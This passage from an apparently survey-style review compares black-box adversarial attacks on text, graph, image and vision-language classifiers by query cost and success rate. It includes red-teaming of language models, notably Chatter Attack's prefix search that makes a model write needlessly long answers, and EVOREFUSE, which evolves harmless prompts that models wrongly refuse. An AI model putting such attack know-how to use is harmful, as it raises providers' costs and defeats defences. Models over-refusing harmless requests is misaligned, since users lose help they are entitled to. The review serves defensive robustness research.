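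| Texts, average length | Rival | Rival's success rate; queries | Bayesian success rate; queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| News items, 39 words | PWWS, greedy | 57.1%; 367 | 77.4%; 217 |
| | TextFooler, greedy | 84.7%; 346 | 96.0%; 154 |
| | PSO | 67.2%; 65,860 | 70.8%; 5,176 |
| Short film reviews, 18 words | PWWS, greedy | 82.0%; 143 | 88.3%; 94 |
| | TextFooler, greedy | 89.2%; 115 | 95.7%; 67 |
| | PSO | 90.9%; 6,299 | 90.9%; 403 |
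| Long film reviews, 243 words | PWWS, greedy | 97.6%; 1,672 | 99.6%; 449 |
| | TextFooler, greedy | 99.1%; 712 | 99.6%; 339 |
| | PSO | 100%; 113,343 | 100%; 352 |

The Bayesian attack needs 34% to 73% fewer queries than the greedy attacks, and it makes many of them in a clean-up stage after it has succeeded. On short film reviews with PWWS's synonyms, it averaged 25 queries without this stage and 94 with it.

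The comparison has no random baseline, which might do well. The attack begins each block with random combinations, which replace most of the words that have several synonyms. This resembles starting an image attack at a random corner of the ε-box. The protein test also suggests that much of the speed comes from changing many positions at once. It is therefore unclear how much the kernel adds, as it was in Shukla and colleagues' attack on images.

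PSO succeeded on every long film review, but these reviews were about 13 times as long as the short ones and took 18 times as many queries. Its very high query counts are therefore not due to the texts being hard to attack.

Genetic algorithms can search the same lists. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* traces this approach to a 2018 attack by Alzantot, who also led the work on GenAttack. In the example above, the two parents, A with D and B with C, both have a margin of −0.3, and with word-by-word crossover one child in four is the successful A with C. Every child is an allowed combination because each of its words comes from the right list, but two replacements that are harmless alone can still clash in one sentence.

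The survey argues that evolutionary search is particularly useful when edits must preserve meaning, structure or function, as with text, graphs and malware. It also warns that studies often change the representation, fitness function and query budget together, which makes it hard to tell what evolution itself contributes. Lee and colleagues' comparison with PSO at least keeps the synonym lists fixed.

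### Flipping edges in a graph

Wan and colleagues' attack, GRABNEL, targets classifiers that assign one label to a whole graph, such as a molecule. Each edit adds a missing edge or removes an existing one. To turn a graph into numbers, the attack labels each node by its own type and its neighbours' types and counts how often each label occurs. A Bayesian linear regression on these counts predicts the margin with an error bar. The computation this regression needs grows only in proportion to the number of queries.

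1. Query a few graphs that differ from the current one by a single flip, and fit the regression.
2. Use a genetic algorithm to find the flips with the highest expected improvement. This step queries only the regression, so a wasteful search does no harm.
3. Query the best of them. Stop if the classifier errs.
4. When the stage's share of the budget runs out, keep the flip that raised the margin most and start the next stage from there.

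The table gives the accuracy of a graph convolutional network, a standard graph classifier, after each attack. The last two searches make one flip per stage.

| Search | PROTEINS | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Random, all flips at once | 19.5% | 67.0% |
| Genetic algorithm | 14.9% | 58.6% |
| Greedy, with white-box gradients | 50.6% | 36.7% |
| Random, one flip per stage | 10.1% | 49.8% |
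| GRABNEL | 10.8% | 35.4% |

On PROTEINS, making one flip at a time is enough, and the regression adds nothing to the final result. On COLLAB, whose graphs have far more edges, the stages account for about 17 points of GRABNEL's lead over plain random search and the regression for about 14. This split is rough because results on COLLAB varied by 7 to 9 points between runs.

The limit on flips was also generous. An average PROTEINS graph has 39 nodes and 73 edges, and the rule allowed about 45 flips with 40 queries each. When Wan and colleagues cut the limit to a thirtieth, or about one flip, GRABNEL lowered accuracy to 52.6% and the staged random search to 60.5%. The regression therefore helps more when successful edits are rare.

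The white-box attack did worse than random guessing on PROTEINS. A gradient describes the effect of slightly changing an edge's weight, but a flip adds or removes the edge entirely. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) adds that two flips together can have the opposite effect to each flip alone.

EvA is a genetic algorithm for a different task, in which the classifier labels every node of one large graph and the attacker tries to cause as many errors as possible. Each candidate is a fixed-length list of edges to flip, so it can never exceed the limit on flips. Crossover cuts two lists at the same random point and joins the first part of one to the second part of the other. Mutation replaces an entry with an edge that touches a node the classifier still labels correctly.

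The fitness is the classifier's accuracy, so the search needs only predicted labels. The number of misclassified nodes shows how well each candidate is doing, which the label of a single image can't show. Accuracy also worked better than cross-entropy, a common training loss that rewards making already misclassified nodes more wrong.

On average, EvA lowered accuracy by about 11% more than the best earlier attack, even though EvA is a black-box method and the leading earlier attacks use gradients. An older genetic algorithm, from *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (2018), performed much worse than those gradient-based attacks, which Akhondzadeh and colleagues attribute to its loss function and mutations. EvA improves with larger populations, and it evaluates a whole population in one pass by joining the candidates into one graph. This saves time, but a provider that charges by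 input size would still bill for every copy.

### Searching for prompts

P-BO attacked vision-language models through the image, but an attacker can also search over the text a model receives. In an evolutionary prompt search, the population consists of prompts, and another language model often mutates them by rewriting. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* describes EVOREFUSE, which evolves harmless instructions that models wrongly refuse, and Q-DIG, which evolves task instructions that make robot-control models fail. Developers then use the results as training data. The survey treats model queries, calls to a judging model and tool calls as separate resources, so counting only target queries can leave out much of what a search uses.

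*Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies Bayesian optimisation to a resource-consumption attack, which raises the provider's costs by making a model write needlessly long answers. It searches for a prefix of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would allow 10^100 possible prefixes. Because the prefix need not mean anything, the search can't use synonym lists to narrow the choice.

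Unlike Lee and colleagues' kernel, this one treats related tokens as close. It is a Matérn-5/2 kernel on the distance between prefixes, with each token represented by its embedding, a list of numbers learned so that tokens with similar uses lie near each other. The search uses the upper confidence bound with β = 2 to pick a prefix, then explores nearby prefixes with up to 16 rounds of random token replacements. The attack is score-based because its objective depends on the model's token probabilities.

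On school mathematics problems, a DeepSeek reasoning model with 7 billion parameters wrote 424 tokens per answer without an attack. Prefixes from random search raised this to 1,532, Bayesian optimisation alone to 5,216, and the full method to 7,847. The objective also mattered, since a separate 3,000-step random search that used only answer length reached 475.

Two genetic methods reached 533 and 851 tokens, but these results are not a fair test of evolutionary search because the methods ran for only ten rounds, had a different objective and used another language model to write the added text.

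Miao and colleagues do not report how many queries their search used in total. Each iteration adds two scored prefixes to the statistical model's data, but the paper does not specify whether that model or the target ranks the random replacements. If the target does, trying one replacement at each of 20 positions for 16 rounds would add 320 queries to an iteration. The results show that the search finds better prefixes than random replacement, but without a total they do not show that it needs fewer queries.

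### Does the ordering from images carry over?

Bayesian optimisation has a larger lead over population methods on text than on images. On text it used between a tenth and a three-hundredth of PSO's queries, whereas on images Ru and colleagues' additive attack used a little under half of GenAttack's. Bayesian optimisation's advantage over other searches on images disappeared above 1,000 queries, but on news items it was still well ahead of PSO at an average of 5,000 queries. However, PSO is a much weaker method than the bandit attack.

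The ranking of methods is less settled on graphs. GRABNEL beat the 2018 genetic algorithm, but EvA also improved greatly on that algorithm, and the two newer attacks solve different tasks. Simple random search is a strong baseline on graphs, as it is on images, if it makes one flip at a time. None of these comparisons includes NES or CMA-ES, which would first need a continuous encoding of words or edges.

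The closest example of meta-learning is RL-S2V, from the same 2018 paper as the older genetic algorithm. It trains an agent on some graphs by querying the target repeatedly, then attacks new graphs without further search. Wan and colleagues found that GRABNEL did better with orders of magnitude fewer queries, including those used for training. However, a trained agent could save few queries in their test, which allowed one flip on graphs of 15 to 20 nodes. Such graphs have only 105 to 190 possible flips, so an attacker could try them all.

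LSH, a greedy text attack, also uses outside knowledge by ranking words with attention models trained on other datasets. On long film reviews, it needed 557 queries compared with 1,672 for PWWS using the same synonyms, but in a separate comparison it needed 770 compared with 712 for TextFooler. LSH also groups similar texts to save queries, so the trained models may not account for all of its advantage over PWWS. Neither RL-S2V nor LSH adapts what it has learned to each new input, so their results don't show whether the nested loops of meta-learning would save queries on words or graphs.

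## How many queries each method needs in direct comparisons

Most experiments on text and graphs compare only a few kinds of search. For image classifiers, several groups have run many attacks on the same images with the same ε and query budget, which removes most of the differences between papers. The remaining differences come from the implementations, since researchers who run these comparisons often include their own attack.

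### A budget of 1,000 queries

Cheng and colleagues compared P-BO with various existing attacks. The table shows results for those that use no surrogate classifier, in untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. Each cell gives the success rate, then the mean number of queries, counting each failure as 1,000 queries. NATTACK is closely related to NES. All seven attacks search over full-size images.

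| Attack | Inception v3 | MobileNet-v2 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 53.6%; 651 | 61.5%; 582 | 41.4%; 726 |
| Bandit, no tiles | 45.8%; 679 | 67.4%; 503 | 42.3%; 705 |
| NATTACK | 78.7%; 486 | 87.1%; 421 | 63.4%; 589 |
| NP-Attack | 75.0%; 536 | 86.9%; 503 | 63.6%; 602 |
| SignHunter | 80.3%; 376 | 81.7%; 389 | 73.0%; 425 |
| Square Attack | 76.8%; 381 | 97.8%; 115 | 71.0%; 423 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 89.2%; 259 | 97.8%; 152 | 77.5%; 395 |

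On Inception v3, Bayesian optimisation used 32% fewer queries than Square Attack and 60% fewer than NES. On the transformer ViT-B/16, it used only 7% fewer queries than Square Attack, and on MobileNet-v2 it used 32% more.

The medians help explain the reversal. On MobileNet-v2, both attacks fooled 97.8% of images, but the median successful attack took 17 queries with Square Attack and 85 with Bayesian optimisation. Square Attack starts with stripes that use the whole perturbation limit, while Bayesian optimisation starts with ten random points. On ViT-B/16, the median was 74 for Square Attack and 140 for Bayesian optimisation, although Bayesian optimisation fooled more images by the end. An attacker with a few dozen queries might therefore do better with Square Attack, even on a network where Bayesian optimisation has the lower mean.

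Bayesian optimisation saved more queries on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. With failures included, it averaged 84 to 96 queries on three networks, compared with 123 to 164 for NP-Attack and 238 to 261 for Square Attack. Under an ℓ2 limit, Bayesian optimisation used only 24% to 42% fewer queries than Square Attack.

Some of the ImageNet attacks also ran in a smaller search space, so the methods can be compared over similar spaces. On Inception v3, the smaller space reduced the mean number of queries from 259 to 157 for Bayesian optimisation, from 679 to 554 for the bandit attack, and from 597 to 415 for RGF (P-RGF without a surrogate). Bayesian optimisation still needed 62% fewer queries than RGF, so its advantage over gradient estimators does not come only from the smaller space.

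Part of the difference may come from the size of the perturbations. RGF uses most of its queries on small steps that measure slopes. Cheng and colleagues' version of Bayesian optimisation scales the perturbations to lie between −1 and 1 and maximises the acquisition function with 50 gradient steps of 0.05. If these are sign steps, as in the paper's definition of this kind of ascent, they can move a value by up to 2.5, which is more than the full range. Many of the chosen perturbations would then lie at or near the corners of the allowed region, where Square Attack also searches. Testing the same model with smaller perturbations would show how much the corners contribute.

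Cheng and colleagues propose their own Bayesian method. They also wrote an implementation of ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which they say performs about as well as Ru and colleagues'. They improved RGF and P-RGF but ran the other attacks with the published code. NES and NATTACK are the only evolutionary methods in the table, which has no genetic algorithm, differential evolution or CMA-ES.

### An independent test with a different winner

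Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), who were not promoting a Bayesian method, surveyed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK* and reran some of them. They compared Shukla and colleagues' score-based Bayesian attack with Square Attack on Inception v3. Square Attack succeeded on more images with the same number of queries and took less computing time.

They had hoped to use the attack of Ru and colleagues, which had higher published success rates. But the code ran extremely slowly and produced no successful attacks, and they got no reply when they asked for help. Much of the evidence that Bayesian optimisation beats Square Attack therefore depends on an implementation by a group that was developing a Bayesian attack.

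The two tests also differed in difficulty. Square Attack fooled about 35% of the images with its first query in Suya and colleagues' test, but needed 100 queries to fool about 38% in Cheng and colleagues' test on the same network. Suya and colleagues used 100 images and a default ε of 16/255, and many of those images evidently needed no search. Results on MobileNet-v2 fit this explanation, since Square Attack beat Bayesian optimisation there by succeeding early. A fair comparison of the two searches would need separate results for images on which Square Attack's initial stripe pattern fails.

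For label-only attacks, Suya and colleagues made a comparison missing from earlier work. They tested Shukla and colleagues' Bayesian attack against RayS, a random search for directions in which the decision boundary is close. The Bayesian attack had a higher success rate at low query counts, so it is useful when the query budget is small. The test had no baseline of random corners or waves, however, so it does not show whether the statistical model helped.

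### A benchmark of 29 query-based attacks

The largest comparison, a benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, covers 16 score-based and 13 label-only attacks. It allows 10,000 queries for an untargeted attack and 100,000 for a targeted one, and limits perturbations to ε = 0.03 in the ℓ∞ norm or 3 in ℓ2. The ImageNet tests use one image from each of 1,000 classes. When Zheng and colleagues repeated a test with five different random samples of this kind, the averages changed little and the attacks ranked in the same order.

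MCG performed best among score-based attacks in both targeted and untargeted tests, with P-RGF close behind. Both use surrogate classifiers. Square Attack was the best score-based random search, as in the earlier tests, and SignHunter was the best of the attacks the benchmark classes as gradient estimators. CISA, which also uses a surrogate, was the best label-only attack, and RayS was the best label-only random search.

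None of the 29 attacks in the benchmark fits a Gaussian process to the target's margin; the one called Bayesian Attack is a transfer method. The benchmark also omits GenAttack and differential evolution, and includes score-based CMA-ES only as a component of CG-Attack. It can therefore show that MCG is strong, but it cannot rank meta-learning against the best Bayesian optimisation and evolutionary methods.

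MCG's first place does not show how much meta-learning contributes, because its generator learns from a surrogate. All five attacks in the benchmark's surrogate category had an advantage over most of the others, and four of them (MCG, P-RGF, BASES and CG-Attack) raised their success rates fastest as the number of queries grew.

Their lead also depends on ε. At ε = 1/255, the highest success rate was 31%. Zheng and colleagues credit this to MCG but report the same figure for Square Attack. At 32/255, every attack reached 100% except NES, which reached 79%. Final success rates therefore show almost no differences between attacks at such a wide limit, and a very tight limit may leave too few successes to separate the leaders.

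Zheng and colleagues also compared target models and found ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, harder to attack than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. They measured difficulty by dividing the mean number of queries per success by the success rate, which gives little weight to failures. If an attack averages 100 queries per success and its success rate drops from 100% to 50%, the ratio rises from 100 to 200, but the mean with each failure counted as 10,000 queries rises from 100 to 5,050. The ranking of targets is plausible and agrees with the low success rates on ViT-B/16 at 1,000 queries, but the ratios understate how much harder the resistant models are to attack.

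Attacks were less successful on smaller versions of the same ImageNet images, even though fewer pixels mean fewer unknowns. If the margin is linear in the pixels, an ℓ∞ attack can gain at most ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. Removing pixels can shrink that sum while making the search easier. But resizing also changes how a network trained on larger images behaves, so the test does not isolate the effect of the number of unknowns. Tiles, by contrast, reduce the number of unknowns without removing any pixels.

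### Giving every attack the same information

An attack with a surrogate should beat one without, so comparing them reveals little about the quality of the search. ODS-RGF uses gradients from surrogate classifiers to choose its search directions, but the original paper compared it with Square Attack, which had no surrogates. Suya and colleagues re-examined this comparison by giving Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way they could. They first ran a transfer attack, then used Square Attack only on the images for which the transfer attack had failed.

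| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, no surrogates | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF, four surrogates | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer attack, then Square Attack, four surrogates | 100% | 117 |

The transfer step cut Square Attack's mean query count by 95%. ODS-RGF looked almost twice as efficient as Square Attack in the original comparison, but it needed more than ten times as many queries when both had equal access to surrogates. Square Attack with the transfer step would also be a useful baseline for testing P-BO and MCG. In P-BO's published comparison, P-RGF uses a surrogate but Square Attack does not.

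The amount of information the target returns also matters. Suya and colleagues found only one published attack designed for services that return scores for just the top few labels, the partial-information version of NES. They adapted Square Attack to run targeted attacks on such services. Like the attack on Google Cloud Vision, the adapted version starts from an image of the target class and gradually moves towards the original image. A threshold on the loss determines when it may move closer, and the attack halves this threshold after ten unsuccessful steps in a row.

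When the attacker could see only the top label and its score and had 100,000 queries, the adapted Square Attack clearly beat NES and succeeded on more than 30% of images. But SignFlip, which uses only the label, did better for most of the run. An attacker who sees scores can also ignore them, so a comparison of score-based attacks in this setting should include label-only methods.

### Targeted attacks and robust targets

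*An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks* (Ughi, Abrol and Tanner, 2020) compared a new attack based on BOBYQA with GenAttack, Square Attack, the parsimonious attack and Frank-Wolfe, a gradient estimator with momentum. Each attack had up to 3,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and 15,000 on ImageNet to make the model predict a chosen class. The models were an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained to resist attacks.

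BOBYQA is a general optimisation method that, like Bayesian optimisation, fits a model to past queries. The attack uses a linear model that does not estimate its uncertainty. It starts with a coarse grid of tiles, takes a batch of unknowns from the regions with the most contrast, and makes one query at the current point and one for each unknown. It then moves to the point the model predicts is best within the limits, queries it, discards the least informative old query and refits the model. After covering the image, it switches to a finer grid.

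In the two-tile example, this attack would query (0, 0) and then change each tile once. Those three points determine a linear margin exactly, so the attack would query (1, 1) next and succeed on its fourth query. A Gaussian process with the ordinary kernel took three or four queries. The linear model needs less computation and could be enough when the margin is close to linear over the permitted range.

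The results on real images partly support this. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with ε equal to 5% of the brightness range, Square Attack succeeded in 97% of attacks within 1,000 queries, the parsimonious attack in 94% and BOBYQA in 88%. On ImageNet, BOBYQA lost less of its success as ε shrank. At the smallest ε tested, its success rate after 15,000 queries was 1.42 times that of Square Attack. A smaller box makes the linear model more accurate and may reduce the advantage of Square Attack's large jumps.

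GenAttack had the lowest success rate in every test except ImageNet with ε at 10% of the range, where it beat Frank-Wolfe. Ru and colleagues also found that GenAttack did poorly at small budgets. However, GenAttack is only one genetic algorithm, and it was not compared with later tile-based evolution strategies.

Training the target to resist attacks changed the ranking. On CIFAR-10 with ε at 5% of the range, the parsimonious attack succeeded 29% of the time within 3,000 queries, Square Attack 25% and BOBYQA 23%. On ImageNet with ε at 10%, the parsimonious attack succeeded 33% of the time within 15,000 queries, Square Attack 7% and BOBYQA 24%. Square Attack's poor result may be partly due to its fixed schedule for the size of the squares, since Yatsura and colleagues found that learned sizes and colours greatly improved targeted attacks.

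Ughi and colleagues also tested attacks that could change only 1,000 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, chosen for their high local contrast. This restricted Square Attack to single-pixel squares, which removed the advantage it gets from their shape. It tied with the parsimonious attack at large ε and fell behind at 5%, while BOBYQA did best at smaller ε. On ImageNet, no attack succeeded within 15,000 queries when it could change only 1,000 values.

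Bayesian optimisation had a larger lead in Cheng and colleagues' untargeted tests on three robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks. With 1,000 queries, it succeeded on 20% to 26% of images, compared with 16% to 19% for NATTACK, 12% to 15% for Square Attack and 8% to 10% for NES. P-RGF, using a surrogate that was also robustly trained, succeeded on slightly fewer images than Bayesian optimisation (19% to 23%), but its median successful attack took only 31 to 33 queries, compared with 112 to 288. P-BO beat both P-RGF and Bayesian optimisation.

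MCG also stayed ahead against robustly trained models in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark. In targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries, its success rate was only 10% to 15% lower against the defended models than against an ordinary ResNet-50. Among label-only attacks, RayS and SFA, both random searches, kept success rates above 70%, while OPT and Sign-OPT often failed on every image. Adversarial training mostly lowered success rates, while adding random noise to the input mostly raised the number of queries, so a comparison that reports only one of these measures could miss the effect of a defence.

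### Which method leads in which situation

The next table shows the leading score-based methods in these comparisons. The rows for up to 1,000 queries use tests by Cheng and colleagues and Suya and colleagues, and the rows for larger budgets use tests by Zheng and colleagues and Ughi and colleagues. Results are for untargeted attacks unless marked otherwise.

| Queries available | Surrogate classifier | Ordinary target | Robustly trained target |
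|---|---|---|---|
| Tens | No | Square Attack where its stripes often succeed; Bayesian optimisation on CIFAR-10 | No evidence |
| Tens | Yes | P-BO ahead of P-RGF; no test against MCG | P-BO ahead of P-RGF, with a robust surrogate |
| Hundreds | No | Bayesian optimisation on five of six networks in one study; Square Attack in the other | Bayesian optimisation, on CIFAR-10 only |
| Hundreds | Yes | P-BO ahead of P-RGF; no test against MCG | P-BO ahead of P-RGF, with a robust surrogate |
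| Thousands | No | Square Attack; no Gaussian-process attack in the test | Parsimonious attack, targeted only |
| Thousands | Yes | MCG, with P-RGF close behind | MCG, targeted only |

P-BO and MCG both lead when the attacker has a surrogate, but no test compares them directly. Both were tested against P-RGF, which was close to MCG at 10,000 queries and well behind P-BO at 1,000. The models, limits and surrogates differed between these tests, so the results do not show that P-BO is better than MCG.

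No population-based evolutionary method leads in any cell of the table, partly because these tests left out the strongest ones, such as CMA-ES on tiles and consensus-based optimisation. Zarzecki and Arabas compared their seven general-purpose methods only with one another, so those methods cannot be placed in the table.

The evidence on transformers comes mainly from ViT-B/16. On full-size images, Bayesian optimisation led by a small margin at 1,000 queries. In a smaller search space, it averaged 280 queries, including failures, against 603 for the bandit attack. RIBA had a lower median query count than Square Attack on this model but a higher mean, so the better choice again depends on how many queries the attacker can make.

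For vision-language models, the direct comparison covers only Bayesian optimisation and two gradient estimators, not Square Attack or CMA-ES. Without a surrogate, Bayesian optimisation removed the main object from 46–79% of captions, and RGF removed it from 28–47%. Adding a surrogate's gradient to RGF raised its success on two models but lowered it on mPLUG-Owl from 47% to 34%.

### Computing time

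Suya and colleagues argue that researchers should report local running time alongside queries. An attacker who runs the target model on their own hardware, for example inside a secure enclave that hides the model's parameters, may pay nothing per query and care mainly about time. When they ranked the label-only attacks by running time instead of queries, the result reversed, and RayS reached a much higher success rate than the Bayesian attack in the same time.

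Square Attack, genetic algorithms, NES and diagonal CMA-ES need little local computation, unlike Gaussian processes and full CMA-ES. Most of MCG's computation happens before the attack, but it still has to fine-tune its generator for each image.

Where the service charges for queries, the computing time of Bayesian optimisation need not matter much. Suwandi and Yin measured 1.14 seconds per query for the standard method, which adds about 32 cents per thousand queries if the computer costs an assumed $1 per hour. The vision-language services discussed earlier charged $1.27 to $1.76 per thousand, so Bayesian optimisation would have to save about 15% to 20% of the queries to pay for its extra computing. Its 32% saving over Square Attack on Inception v3 would be enough, but its 7% saving on ViT-B/16 would not. This estimate is rough because the timing comes from small images and the computing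 cost per query rises during an attack.

P-BO takes extra computation because each of the 50 steps that maximise the acquisition function needs a gradient from the surrogate. An attack of 1,000 queries could require about 50,000 gradients for each starting point. That may be worthwhile when the target charges for queries or limits them, but Cheng and colleagues don't report the running times needed to calculate the trade-off.

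Even a transfer attack, which sends no search queries, can take a long time to run locally. Suya and colleagues compared several in targeted attacks against DenseNet-201. After 100 steps, SMI-FGSM had a slightly higher success rate than MIDI-FGSM. But MIDI-FGSM ran nearly twice as fast, and it had the higher success rate when both were given 30 minutes per batch of five images. Its success rate rose from below 20% at the usual 40 steps to nearly 80% with enough time.

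It is difficult to choose when to stop because success on the surrogates poorly predicts success on the target. The perturbations fooled every surrogate almost immediately, but further steps kept improving the results on DenseNet-201. Against a robustly trained Inception v3, an untargeted attack peaked after about ten steps, even though its loss on the surrogates kept improving. An attacker who can query the target could test candidates from several stages of the transfer attack, using one query for each.
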